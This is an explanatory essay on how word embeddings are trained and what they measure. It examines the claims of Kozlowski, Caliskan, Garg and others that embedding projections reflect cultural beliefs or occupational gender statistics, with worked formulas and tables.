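# Do Word Embeddings Reflect Social Facts or Cultural Associations?

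## How word embeddings are made and what they could be measuring

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a list of numbers, called a vector. A computer learns these numbers from the words that appear around each word in a large body of text, called the corpus. The numbers, typically a few hundred per word, are coordinates in a space with that many dimensions, and words that people use in similar ways end up near one another.

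Engineers built word embeddings to help computers process language. Social scientists then noticed that the distances between words also seem to hold information about society. "Nurse", for instance, tends to be closer to words for women than to words for men. When the corpus is a decade of books or a newspaper archive, such distances look like a record of how people of the time thought, or perhaps of how they lived. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, describes researchers using embeddings to trace stereotypes in periods without survey data, and adds that it remains unclear what kind of meaning embeddings capture, "or whether they capture any meaning at all". The position of "nurse" might be evidence that most nurses are women, that people think of nurses as women, or merely that writers use "nurse" and "woman" in similar sentences. Choosing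 between these readings requires knowing how embeddings are made.

### Learning from neighbouring words

In the textbook chapter *Embeddings*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain the principle with "ongchoi," a word few English readers know. Suppose the word appears in sentences saying that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Anyone who has seen spinach and chard described in similar ways will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green, and it is. Linguists in the 1950s generalized this reasoning into the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

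The best-known way to automate the guess is skip-gram, one of two training methods in the word2vec software package. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced it, and *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, a shortcut that makes training fast. Each word starts with two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the target word and one for when it is a neighbour of the target. The program moves through the corpus one word at a time. In "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", if the target is "apricot" and the window is two words on each side, the real neighbours are "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a". For each real neighbour, the program also draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, such as "aardvark" and "seven".

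The program multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results to get their dot product, which it uses to compute a probability that the pair really occurred in the text. It then adjusts the numbers in the vectors so that "apricot" and "jam" get a higher dot product and "apricot" and "aardvark" a lower one. Researchers choose k, the number of random words per real neighbour. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. After training, which uses no human-supplied labels or definitions, researchers usually keep the target vectors and discard the neighbour vectors.

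A word embedding depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with society. Jurafsky and Martin report that the nearest words to "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools with a window of two words, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" with a window of five. Random starting values and individual documents also affect the result, so they advise anyone studying a particular corpus to train several embeddings on resampled documents and average them.

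The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v| |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths matters because frequent words tend to have longer vectors. The textbook's example uses raw counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near each target word. "Cherry" has the counts (442, 8, 2), "digital" has (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" has (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine is 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

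"Digital" and "information" score high in this calculation because they have the same neighbours, whether or not they ever appear in the same sentence. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which will lie close together if both appear near "work" and "office", even if no text mentions them together. Linguists call this second-order co-occurrence, to distinguish it from first-order co-occurrence, in which words such as "wrote" and "book" appear near each other.

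*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how far indirect associations between words can shape an embedding. In embeddings of English Wikipedia, the months of the year form a circle in calendar order. The circle reappeared even after the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table of word statistics and recomputed the embedding. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", "beach" does the reverse, and enough words have seasonal patterns like these to put the months back in order. The same must hold for social associations. The position of "nurse" relative to "woman" depends on sentences that mention both, but also on the other words that appear near either one.

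### What the training computes

Skip-gram looks like a guessing game, and at first nobody had worked out what quantity it was estimating. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, supplied the answer. Take one word w and one neighbour c. Each real occurrence of the pair pushes their dot product up, and each random draw of the pair pushes it down. The number of random draws is k times the number of co-occurrences one would expect by chance, given how common the two words are. The pushes balance when

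w·c = log(observed / expected) − log k

The first term on the right has a name, pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Suppose one word makes up a thousandth of the corpus and another a five-hundredth. By chance, the two would make up one in 500,000 word pairs. If they actually make up one in 50,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI, in natural logarithms, is 2.30. With k = 5, training pushes their dot product towards 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69.

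So the whole embedding is a compressed version of a very large table, with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and a PMI in every cell. It factorises the table only approximately, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table with, in Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus, 189,533 rows and as many columns. With k = 5, their 100-dimensional vectors ended 39.3% away from the best attainable value of the training objective, and their 1,000-dimensional vectors 7.13% away. The compression also produces the second-order effects, since words with similar rows get similar vectors. GloVe, the other embedding method that social scientists often use, starts from an explicit table of co-occurrence counts. Karkada and colleagues put it in the same class as word2vec because both learn only from pairwise co-occurrence.

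Two corpora with the same co-occurrence counts yield the same embedding, apart from random variation, even if one contains accurate reports and the other fiction. Word order within the window makes no difference, and neither does negation. "The nurse was not a woman" adds one to the count for "nurse" and "woman", just as "the nurse was a woman" would. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found that an embedding reproduces the human preference for flowers over insects "with no direct experience of the world". An embedding can reflect a fact about the world only if that fact affected what people wrote.

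### Two formulas for reading off an association

Researchers mostly use two calculations. The first is projection, which places a word on an axis between two opposites. To build a gender axis, one subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", does the same for "he" and "she" and for other such pairs, and averages the differences. The projection of a word is then its cosine with the axis:

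axis = average of (woman − man), (she − he), …

projection(w) = cos(w, axis)

A two-dimensional example with one word pair shows the arithmetic. If "woman" is (0.8, 0.6) and "man" is (−0.8, 0.6), their difference is (1.6, 0), so the axis runs along the first coordinate. "Nurse" at (0.6, 0.8) then has a projection of 0.6, towards the feminine end, and "carpenter" at (−0.28, 0.96) has a projection of −0.28, towards the masculine end. Kozlowski and colleagues built an axis of affluence in this way from pairs such as "rich" and "poor" or "priceless" and "worthless". "Golf" and "tennis" projected towards the rich end, "boxing" towards the poor end, and "baseball" close to zero.

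Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, worked out what a projection amounts to in terms of the corpus. They used a single pair of words, x and y, left the word's vector at its full length and assumed that the factorisation is perfect. In that case

projection(w) = constant × log [ p(w|x) / p(w|y) ]

where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. The constant depends on the pair and not on w. A projection is therefore, ideally, a log-ratio of two rates of co-occurrence.

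Real embeddings depart unevenly from the ideal, and can overstate a stereotype even relative to their own corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared the gender association implied by the raw counts with the one in the finished vectors, on a scale where negative values are female. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength hardly changed, from 0.125 in the counts to 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words with a gender stereotype, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, and "architect" went from slightly female (−0.063) to male (0.162). The comparison relies on an estimated constant, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. Second-order similarity would explain the direction of the changes, because stereotyped words share many neighbours with gendered ones, and compression draws them closer than their direct co-occurrences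 warrant.

The second calculation is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues modelled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word gets a score,

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

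and the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

For example, X could contain "nurse" and "librarian", with scores of 0.3 and 0.1 for closeness to female rather than male words, and Y could contain "plumber" and "carpenter", with −0.3 and −0.1. The averages differ by 0.4, and dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.224, gives a d of 1.79. For flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes, Caliskan and colleagues obtained a d of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original test on 32 people. Their p-value is the share of random regroupings of the target words that give a larger difference. They warn that d and the p-value do not mean the same as in the human test, because the "subjects" are words.

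A large d means that two groups of words separate cleanly, but the association may still be weak. Dividing all four scores in the example by ten leaves d at 1.79, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that with only one target word in each set, d is always 2 or −2, however weak the association. They used this to show that "door" comes out as more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", and more female if they are "man" and "woman". Longer word lists make such results less likely. Unequal word frequencies can also distort the scores.

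### Language models

All of this concerns static embeddings, which have one vector per word. "May" the month and "may" the verb share a vector if the software ignores capitals. A language model is a larger program that learns to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it, and its vector for a word changes with the context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the model's vectors for the months came closer to a circle from one processing stage to the next. They also found that much of the geometry of word embeddings recurs in language models. But the models that people talk to have also gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, point out how little one can expect from a model that has only learned to predict text. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*,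 describe the process as making a trained model more helpful or better at following instructions, through worked examples of many tasks and through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from experience instead of copying text. People's judgements of what makes a good answer influence the model at this stage, so when an assistant portrays nurses differently from the actual workforce, the corpus is only one possible cause.

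### Material facts, cultural associations and textual associations

The proportion of nurses who are women is a material fact, which one can check against employment records without asking what anyone writes or believes. How feminine people consider nursing to be is a cultural association, a link between ideas that members of a group share, and researchers usually measure it with surveys. The tendency of "nurse" to occur among the same words as "woman" in a given corpus is a textual association. Of the three, an embedding directly measures only the textual association.

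Social facts, people's beliefs and what they write often agree. Most nurses are women, people know it, and they write accordingly. This agreement makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a projection that matches the employment records may match a survey of beliefs just as well. To tell which it reflects, researchers need an outside measure, or benchmark, for each, and preferably cases where the two disagree.

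Theories of meaning do not by themselves justify inferring social facts from word embeddings. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the distributional hypothesis. On the weak reading, a word's meaning, whatever that is, correlates with patterns in its use. On the strong reading, the pattern of use is the meaning, without reference to anything outside language. Either reading gives some support to Kozlowski and colleagues, who take positions in the embedding space to reflect a shared cultural system. Neither supports inferring the number of women in nursing, which requires separate evidence that the way writers mention nurses tracks who the nurses are.

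### How a workforce turns into word counts

People do not write about things in proportion to how often they occur, a mismatch called reporting bias. A simple case shows how this affects a comparison with official statistics. Suppose women are 10%, 45% and 90% of the workers in three occupations, and in all three, writers mention each man three times as often as each woman. For every 100 workers in the first occupation, the 10 women get 10 mentions and the 90 men get 270, so women receive 10 of the 280 mentions.

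| Women's share of workers | Women's share of mentions | Log-odds, workers | Log-odds, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | −2.20 | −3.30 |
| 45% | 21.4% | −0.20 | −1.30 |
| 90% | 75% | 2.20 | 1.10 |

The log-odds of a share p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. On that scale the reporting bias is a plain subtraction:

log-odds in text = log-odds in the world + log(1/3)

The log-odds for every occupation fall by 1.10. The occupations stay in the same order, but their percentages are wrong by 6, 24 and 15 points, and an occupation close to balance looks almost four-fifths male. The correlation between the two columns is still exactly 1 for log-odds and 0.98 for percentages, so a researcher who saw only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the text matches the workforce.

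Even the order of the occupations is reliable only if the bias is the same in all of them. Suppose writers mention women in the first occupation three times as often as men, per head, because women there are a novelty. Women's share of mentions there rises to 25%, above the 21.4% in the occupation where they are nearly half the workers.

Levels are even harder to recover from an embedding. Under Ethayarajh and colleagues' formula, a word scores zero on a gender axis when it occurs near "woman" and near "man" in proportion to how common those two words are in the whole corpus, which need not correspond to a workforce that is half female. If men got three times as much attention as women in every kind of writing, that factor would cancel out of the projections, but it would remain if they got the extra attention only in writing about work. A researcher cannot tell these two situations apart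 from the projections alone. To convert projections into percentages, a researcher has to fit a line between them and a benchmark such as a census. The fitted intercept then absorbs any constant shift in log-odds, whatever its size, and the shift does not affect the correlation.

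## Techno, jazz and journalism: the argument that embeddings show culture

In a 2018 preprint of *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues argue that embeddings record the associations that people in a society share, right or wrong. They say embeddings contain bias only because they "accurately reflect cultural systems that are themselves rife with bias". Cases in which fact and belief disagree are hard to find, but the preprint gives two, techno music and journalism. To check their claim, Kozlowski and colleagues used a survey to measure what people believe.

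### The survey

The researchers had 398 people in the United States rate 59 items through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The items were 11 occupations, 10 pieces of clothing, nine sports, eight first names, and seven each of foods, vehicles and music genres. Respondents rated items such as steak on a scale from 0, "very feminine", to 100, "very masculine". Two more scales ran from white to African American and from working class to upper class. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population by sex, education and race, and released the averages in a repository titled *Geometry of Culture*. Steak averaged 75 on the gender scale and salad about 30. Socks, which have no obvious gender or race, averaged 53 for gender and 48 for race.

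The researchers then compared each item's average rating with its projection in four embeddings, each trained on a different kind of text. The table shows the correlations. A value of 1 would mean that ratings and projections lie on a straight line, and a value of 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| Text behind the embedding | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News articles | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
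| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Books, 2000–2012 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The embeddings match respondents' answers well on gender in every set of texts and moderately well on class. On race, the match ranges from good in news articles to almost none in books. This may be partly because respondents disagreed with one another more about class and race than about gender. The book text comes from Google Ngrams, a collection of short word sequences from digitised books. In their 2019 article, Kozlowski and colleagues suspect that the many technical reports and scientific works in this collection seldom mention race. The researchers had also converted the text to lower case, which left them with four pairs of words for the race axis instead of six. They point out that lower-case "black" and "white" are also colour words, so an axis built from them picks up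 associations that have nothing to do with race.

The choice of items also affects the correlations. The researchers selected words they expected to differ widely on the three scales, and took the first names from lists of the names that best predicted whether a child born in California was Black or white. A random sample of nouns would probably have given lower correlations. On race, respondents put only nine of the 59 items clearly on the African American side (four first names, three music genres, basketball and boxing). Much of the race correlation must therefore depend on whether an embedding separates those nine from the other 50.

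A second comparison in the preprint shows where the match is good and where it fails. It covers every pair of items that the respondents rated significantly differently, such as steak and salad on gender, and measures how often the Google News embedding puts the two in the same order as the respondents did. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

| Pairs in the same order as in the survey | Gender | Class | Race |
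|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 95% | 86% | 100% |
| Music genres | 74% | 100% | 94% |
| Occupations | 92% | 53% | 36% |
| All items together | 84% | 71% | 64% |

The embedding did worse than guessing on the race of occupations. The 2019 article revises the figure to 51.5%, which is still no better than guessing. So even in the corpus with the best overall match on race, projections do not follow public opinion on every subject. They do follow it in the areas from which the preprint takes its two examples, the race of music genres (techno) and the gender of occupations (journalism).

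### Techno

In the Google News embedding, hip hop, rap and jazz all project towards the Black end of the race axis, in line with their history as African American music. Techno projects towards the white end, near punk and bluegrass, although music historians trace it to Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s. The survey respondents also rated techno towards the white side, at 32, compared with 64 for jazz, 80 for hip hop and 84 for rap. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the embedding captured what the public associates with techno, and that this association no longer reflects the music's history.

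But the survey asked respondents to place the word "techno" on a scale from white to African American, not to say who invented the music. Someone who knew about techno's origins in Detroit could still have answered 32 while thinking of today's DJs or crowds. The rating shows that Americans do not strongly associate techno with Black people, but they may still know where the music came from. Only about 26 of the 398 respondents were African American, too few to reveal much about where Black Americans would place it.

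The ratings for jazz suggest that respondents considered more than a genre's origins. Black Americans created both jazz and rap, but jazz scored 20 points lower, perhaps because people were also thinking of its present-day musicians and audiences.

"Techno is Black" can be a claim about who invented the music, who performs it now or who listens to it. The preprint compares the embedding with the inventors and has no figures for performers or listeners. If most performers and listeners were white when the news articles were written, the projection matches two material facts as well as a belief, and the example cannot show which of these the embedding reflects. The preprint's argument depends on the inventors being the right benchmark, but it gives no reason for choosing them. Arguably, they are the least likely of the three groups to influence the corpus, since concert reviews and album announcements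 are usually about current performers.

The word pairs used to build the race axis may also have affected techno's position. Two of the six pairs are "African"/"European" and "African"/"Caucasian". A word that often appears in the same contexts as "European" will move towards the white end, whatever the race of the people involved. Techno has had a large following in Germany and elsewhere in Europe for decades, so news articles about it probably mention European places more than articles about rap do. Rebuilding the axis from only the "black" and "white" pairs would show how much of techno's position comes from geography.

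### Nurses, engineers and journalists

In their preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate embedding on American books from each decade of the twentieth century and tracked three occupations along the gender axis. "Nurse" stays feminine and "engineer" stays masculine throughout, but both move towards the middle. "Journalist" moves from the masculine side to the feminine side over the century.

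The nursing and engineering workforces changed in the same directions. Between 1983 and 1999, women's share of registered nurses in the United States fell from 95.8% to 92.9%, and their share of engineers rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Women entered journalism too, but men still held most newspaper jobs at the end of the century. The American Press Institute's *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?* puts women at 36.9% of newspaper newsroom staff and 39.6% of reporters in 1999. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers total minority and female newsroom workforce* dates the same counts a year earlier, but the difference hardly matters because the share stayed between 36% and 38% until 2015.

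"Journalist" became feminine in books while the newsroom remained mostly male, and survey respondents also rated the word slightly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues connect this with the work of gender scholars, who describe a feminisation of journalism's culture in the late twentieth century, as media companies began to cater to female consumers. They warn that embeddings "do not provide direct information about material, on-the-ground realities". The techno and journalism examples suggest that embeddings reflect belief rather than fact when the two differ.

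The belief about journalists is weak, however. "Journalist" averaged 47.8 in the survey, 2.2 points on the feminine side of the midpoint, with a standard error of 0.9. Without the weighting it averaged 48.6. "Nurse" scored 26, "doctor" 60, "lawyer" 62 and "engineer" 70. Respondents evidently thought of journalists as less masculine than doctors, lawyers or engineers. But they may not have believed that most journalists were women, because someone who considers journalism a job for either sex would answer about 50, even if they knew that most journalists were men.

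The size of the male majority depends on who counts as a journalist. The preprint cites the *2017 Survey* (2017) by the American Society of News Editors (ASNE) for its statement that men still dominated the profession. The survey covers 598 newspapers and 63 online-only news sites. According to Poynter's *ASNE's latest diversity survey shows some progress* (2017), women were 38.9% of employees at the daily newspapers and 47.8% at the online-only publications. The survey left out magazines and broadcasters, but the journalists in books include magazine writers, television correspondents and characters in novels. Even within newspapers, the share of women varied by job in 1999, from 26% of photographers and artists to 40% of copy and layout editors, according to the American Press Institute. A benchmark for the word "journalist" would need to cover the people writers call journalists, and newspaper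 staff figures are only a rough substitute.

The data also come from different periods: the projection is from books of the 1990s, and the survey ratings are from 2016 and 2017. The newspaper figures barely changed in between, so the comparison with the workforce still holds, but nobody knows how Americans in the 1990s would have rated the job's femininity. The 2016 ratings might reflect two more decades of women on television news.

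### The zero point of the gender axis

The journalism example also depends on the assumption that a word on the feminine side of the axis should name a mostly female occupation. But in Ethayarajh and colleagues' idealised formula, zero marks the balance of female and male words in the whole corpus, regardless of the share of women in the occupation.

Suppose that female words such as "she" and "woman" make up 25% of all gendered words in a decade's books, and that near "journalist" they make up 37%, the same as women's share of newspaper staff. The odds near "journalist" are 0.37/0.63 = 0.587, and the odds in the corpus are 0.25/0.75 = 0.333. The projection is then proportional to

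log(0.587 / 0.333) = 0.57

This is positive, so "journalist" projects feminine even though the books mention women in journalism exactly as often as newspapers employed them. The 25% is invented, but any share below 37% gives the same sign. The real axis averages ten word pairs and the real embedding is only approximately ideal, so the 0.57 should not be read as an estimate. But the example shows that the striking shift of "journalist" from masculine to feminine could have happened in an embedding that tracked the workforce perfectly.

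The same arithmetic weakens the nurse example. Suppose female words make up 90% of the gendered words near "nurse" throughout the century, while their share of all gendered words rises from 20% to 30% because authors write more about women. The value for "nurse" would then fall from 3.58 to 3.04, making the word less feminine even if no men entered nursing. "Engineer" is better evidence because it became less masculine, even though the same general change would have made it more masculine.

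Comparing occupations within one decade avoids most of this trouble, because they share the same baseline. If "journalist" were more feminine in the embedding than an occupation with a larger share of women, that would count as a departure from workforce shares, though reporting bias can differ between occupations. If the only comparisons are nurses, who were 93% women in 1999, and engineers, who were 11%, we can predict only that "journalist" will fall somewhere between them, which could be on either side of zero.

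### What the published article kept

The 2019 article has a different focus and keeps only part of the techno example. It still plots the seven music genres and describes techno, punk and bluegrass as "similarly white", but it omits the passage about Detroit. It also replaces the histories of "nurse", "engineer" and "journalist" with a study of how the meanings of social class changed over the century. The techno and journalism examples, used to argue that embeddings follow belief when belief and fact differ, appear in full only in the preprint.

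With longer or slightly different lists of word pairs, the correlations for race also changed, to 0.75 for news, 0.44 for web pages and 0.27 for books. Because of the weak result for books, the article leaves race out of its historical analysis, as the preprint did. According to an editors' note, the journal corrected the music plot and the table of correctly ordered pairs after the article first appeared online. Techno remained close to the white genres after all these changes.

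The preprint warned that culture can differ from material fact, whereas the article mostly warns that text can differ from culture. Authors may emphasise or hide an association to suit their purpose, and poor and marginalised people seldom get their words into the books that Google scanned. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore limit their historical conclusions to a "literary public". By this account, a projection from books reflects the beliefs of people who wrote and published, which may differ from the population's.

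The article does test embeddings against beliefs from the past. In 1958 psychologists published ratings of 360 words by 30 college students on 20 scales, such as hard to soft and kind to cruel. Kozlowski and colleagues built the same 20 axes in an embedding of books from the 1950s and projected 349 of the words onto them. All 20 correlations with the students' ratings were positive and statistically significant, and six exceeded 0.60. The match was generally weaker on scales where the students had placed most words near the middle, such as rounded to angular. Thirty students are a small and unusual sample, but the result makes it more plausible that an embedding of old books can substitute for a survey that nobody conducted. It cannot show whether embeddings follow belief or fact when the two disagree, because there are no factual data on kindness or cruelty to compare the words with.

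### How often the rule holds

Two examples chosen to illustrate a point cannot show how often embeddings match belief rather than fact, and the preprint contains a case that does not fit. Kozlowski and colleagues projected the names of recent presidents, vice presidents and candidates onto an axis from liberal to conservative. The Google News embedding sorted them by party, except that Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, landed among the Republicans. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute this to Carter's religious conservatism. The survey had no question about politicians, but few Americans who remember Carter would take him for a Republican, so the embedding probably departed from both fact and public belief about his party. His placement may simply reflect that his name and the word "conservative" appear in similar contexts.

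The ordering of occupations by race suggests the same thing. People's ratings of how Black or white a job is were almost unrelated to where the embedding placed it, and the preprint does not examine whether the embedding came any closer to the actual workforce. That comparison is easy to make for gender, because official statistics list the share of women in hundreds of occupations. Several teams have made it for whole lists of occupations, which avoids picking individual examples but still requires choosing a benchmark.

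## Women's share of occupations: embeddings compared with labour statistics

Caliskan and colleagues reported the closest match yet between an embedding and official statistics, which is the best evidence that embeddings contain facts about the world. They scored how strongly each of 50 occupation words was associated with women in an embedding trained on web text. The scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in the United States in 2015.

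### The factual association test

Caliskan and colleagues call their method the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, or WEFAT. It needs a list of words and, for each word, a number that one can check outside the text, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. Each word also gets a score from the embedding:

s(w) = [average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

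Here A contains eight female words, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter", and B contains eight male words. A linear regression then tests whether the scores predict the percentages.

The numerator is the word score from WEAT. The new step is to divide it by a standard deviation calculated separately for each word. Suppose "nurse" has cosines of 0.5 with "she", 0.3 with "woman", and 0.2 with both "he" and "man". The female and male averages differ by 0.2 and the standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.122, so the score is 1.63. Halving all four cosines would not change the score. The score therefore measures how well the cosines with "nurse" separate the female words from the male ones. If the two lists are the same length, it always lies between −2 and 2.

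Caliskan and colleagues took the occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many official category names have several words, but the embedding only has vectors for single words, so they shortened names such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped categories whose names they couldn't reduce to one word. The final list includes "plumber", "electrician", "receptionist" and "hairdresser".

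A correlation of 0.90 means that a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation (r²). If women's shares across a list of jobs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an assumed figure), predictions from the line would typically miss by about 13 points. That is accurate enough to distinguish plumbers from receptionists, but not an occupation with 45% women from one with 55%. The correlation could also be this high even if the text gave working men far more attention than working women.

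### Names, and the word "veridical"

Caliskan and colleagues ran the same test on 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly, Casey and Jordan. They divided the range from all-male to all-female into ten equal bands and took the most popular names from each, so that a few obvious cases like John and Mary could not produce a high correlation by themselves. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

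The researchers suggest that the match is weaker for names than for occupations because the census figures were old. Words with several meanings probably contributed too. To reduce this problem, they removed the 20% of names whose vectors were least similar to those of other names. But the list still included "Jordan", which is also a country, and "Jean", which is a man's name in French.

The names are arguably better evidence than the occupations on whether embeddings reflect facts or beliefs, despite the lower correlation. A writer who mentions a man called Kelly will call him "he", whatever readers associate with the name, so the sex of real people directly affects the word counts. Stereotypes can influence who gets written about, or what novelists call their characters, but they have less scope to affect the counts for names than for occupations such as nurse and engineer.

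Caliskan and colleagues call both associations "simply veridical", meaning that they agree with reality. They contrast them with morally neutral biases, such as the preference for flowers over insects, and with problematic ones about race or gender. The label fits, since the scores track the statistics, but it does not establish where the embedding got the association. A veridical association can also be a stereotype. To explain WEAT, their test for stereotypes, they use "nurse", "teacher" and "librarian" as one set of example words and "programmer", "engineer" and "scientist" as the other. All six are also among the 50 occupations in the factual test.

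The result for names also holds in more recent systems. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, placed 470 first names on a gender axis inside four openly available language models. In all four, a name's position correlated strongly with the percentage of women among Americans with that name, according to Social Security records. (They stretched the percentages at both ends of the scale, where most names lie, so the correlation is not with the raw figures.)

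An and colleagues then added an occupation to the sentence. Names moved towards the female end after a mostly female occupation and towards the male end after a mostly male one, and names common to both sexes moved most. A good statistician would make the same adjustment, so the shift need not be a stereotype overriding a fact. If half of all people called Jordan are women and 90% of nurses are women, a nurse called Jordan is probably a woman.

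### A century of occupations

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison into the past. They averaged the vectors of female words into one vector f and those of male words into another, m, and scored each occupation by the difference between two distances:

score(w) = |w − m| − |w − f|

A positive score means the word lies closer to the female average. In the Google News embedding, these scores had a correlation of 0.71 (r² = 0.499) with the gap between women's and men's shares of each occupation in 2015. Among professional occupations alone, r² was 0.595. The fitted line passed close to the origin, so occupations with similar numbers of men and women had scores near zero.

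For the historical comparison, Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings of books and other texts, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, and census records that use the same job categories throughout. The scores correlated significantly with women's share in every decade, but r² was as low as 0.123. A single line fitted to all the decades did almost as well as a model with a separate term for each decade (r² of 0.236 against 0.298). They conclude that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade.

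In the embeddings, the words for occupations with more women seem to have been more feminine in every decade, though by varying amounts. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017 preprint) measures women's share in log-odds. A rise of 0.01 in the embedding score was associated with a rise of 0.47 in the log-odds in the 1910s but only 0.22 in the 1990s, and r² fell from 0.268 to 0.107 over the same period. A second way of computing the embeddings gave steadier results, with r² between 0.24 and 0.32 throughout.

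Garg and colleagues also report that the historical embeddings have a constant bias towards men, so that even occupations with equal numbers of men and women are closer to male words. Yet they wrote in the preprint that the line for each decade passes approximately through the origin, which seems to imply no such bias.

The two statements can both be true, because they answer different questions. The preprint's regressions predict women's share from the embedding score. Over all decades, the line is

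log-odds of women's share = 36.0 × score + 0.06

so an occupation with a score of zero should be close to half female. The lean concerns the reverse prediction, from share to score. The average log-odds in the preprint's data was about −1.73, or 15% women, and the average score was therefore about −0.050. With an r² of 0.235, the reverse line has a slope of 0.235 / 36.0 = 0.0065, which gives an occupation with equal numbers a predicted score of

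−0.050 + 0.0065 × 1.73 = −0.038

This is well on the male side. When two quantities correlate weakly, predicting one from the other gives a value near its average, and the average occupation in these books had a mostly male workforce and a male score. The reverse line is the right one for estimating how books treated a balanced occupation. But few occupations were balanced for most of the century, so the estimate of −0.038 depends on extending the line beyond most of the data.

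If the lean is real, reporting bias would explain it, provided that writers favoured men more when writing about work than in other writing. The distance formula could also produce a lean by itself, because an average of several vectors is shorter when they point in more varied directions. For example, if the averages f and m have lengths 0.6 and 0.5, an occupation vector of length 1 at right angles to both is √1.36 = 1.166 from f and √1.25 = 1.118 from m. The occupation therefore counts as male by 0.048, although it has no association with either. Rescaling both averages to length 1 would remove this effect.

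### How much depends on the list and the text

The correlation of 0.90 is at the top of a wide range. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) made an independent check with British employment statistics and found a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in an embedding of Wikipedia and news agency reports. When they removed the direction from "herself" to "himself" from every vector, the correlation dropped to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the match therefore depended on this gender direction, as one would expect if the match comes from how often the occupation words appear near "he" and "she".

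The preprint by Garg and colleagues contains two weaker results, from GloVe embeddings of the same kinds of text that the other teams used.

| Comparison with women's share of occupations | Text | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues, US | Web pages | 0.81 |
| Garg and colleagues, US | Google News | 0.50 |
| Sutton and colleagues, UK | Wikipedia and news agencies | 0.32 |
| Garg and colleagues (preprint), US | Web pages | 0.13 |
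| Garg and colleagues (preprint), US | Wikipedia and news agencies | 0.09 |

For web pages, r² is 0.81 in one study and 0.13 in the other. The social facts and the source of the text were the same in both, so most of the gap must come from the researchers' choices. One possible cause is the scoring formula. Unlike Garg and colleagues, Caliskan and colleagues divide by a separate standard deviation for each word, which removes differences between words in how large their cosines tend to be.

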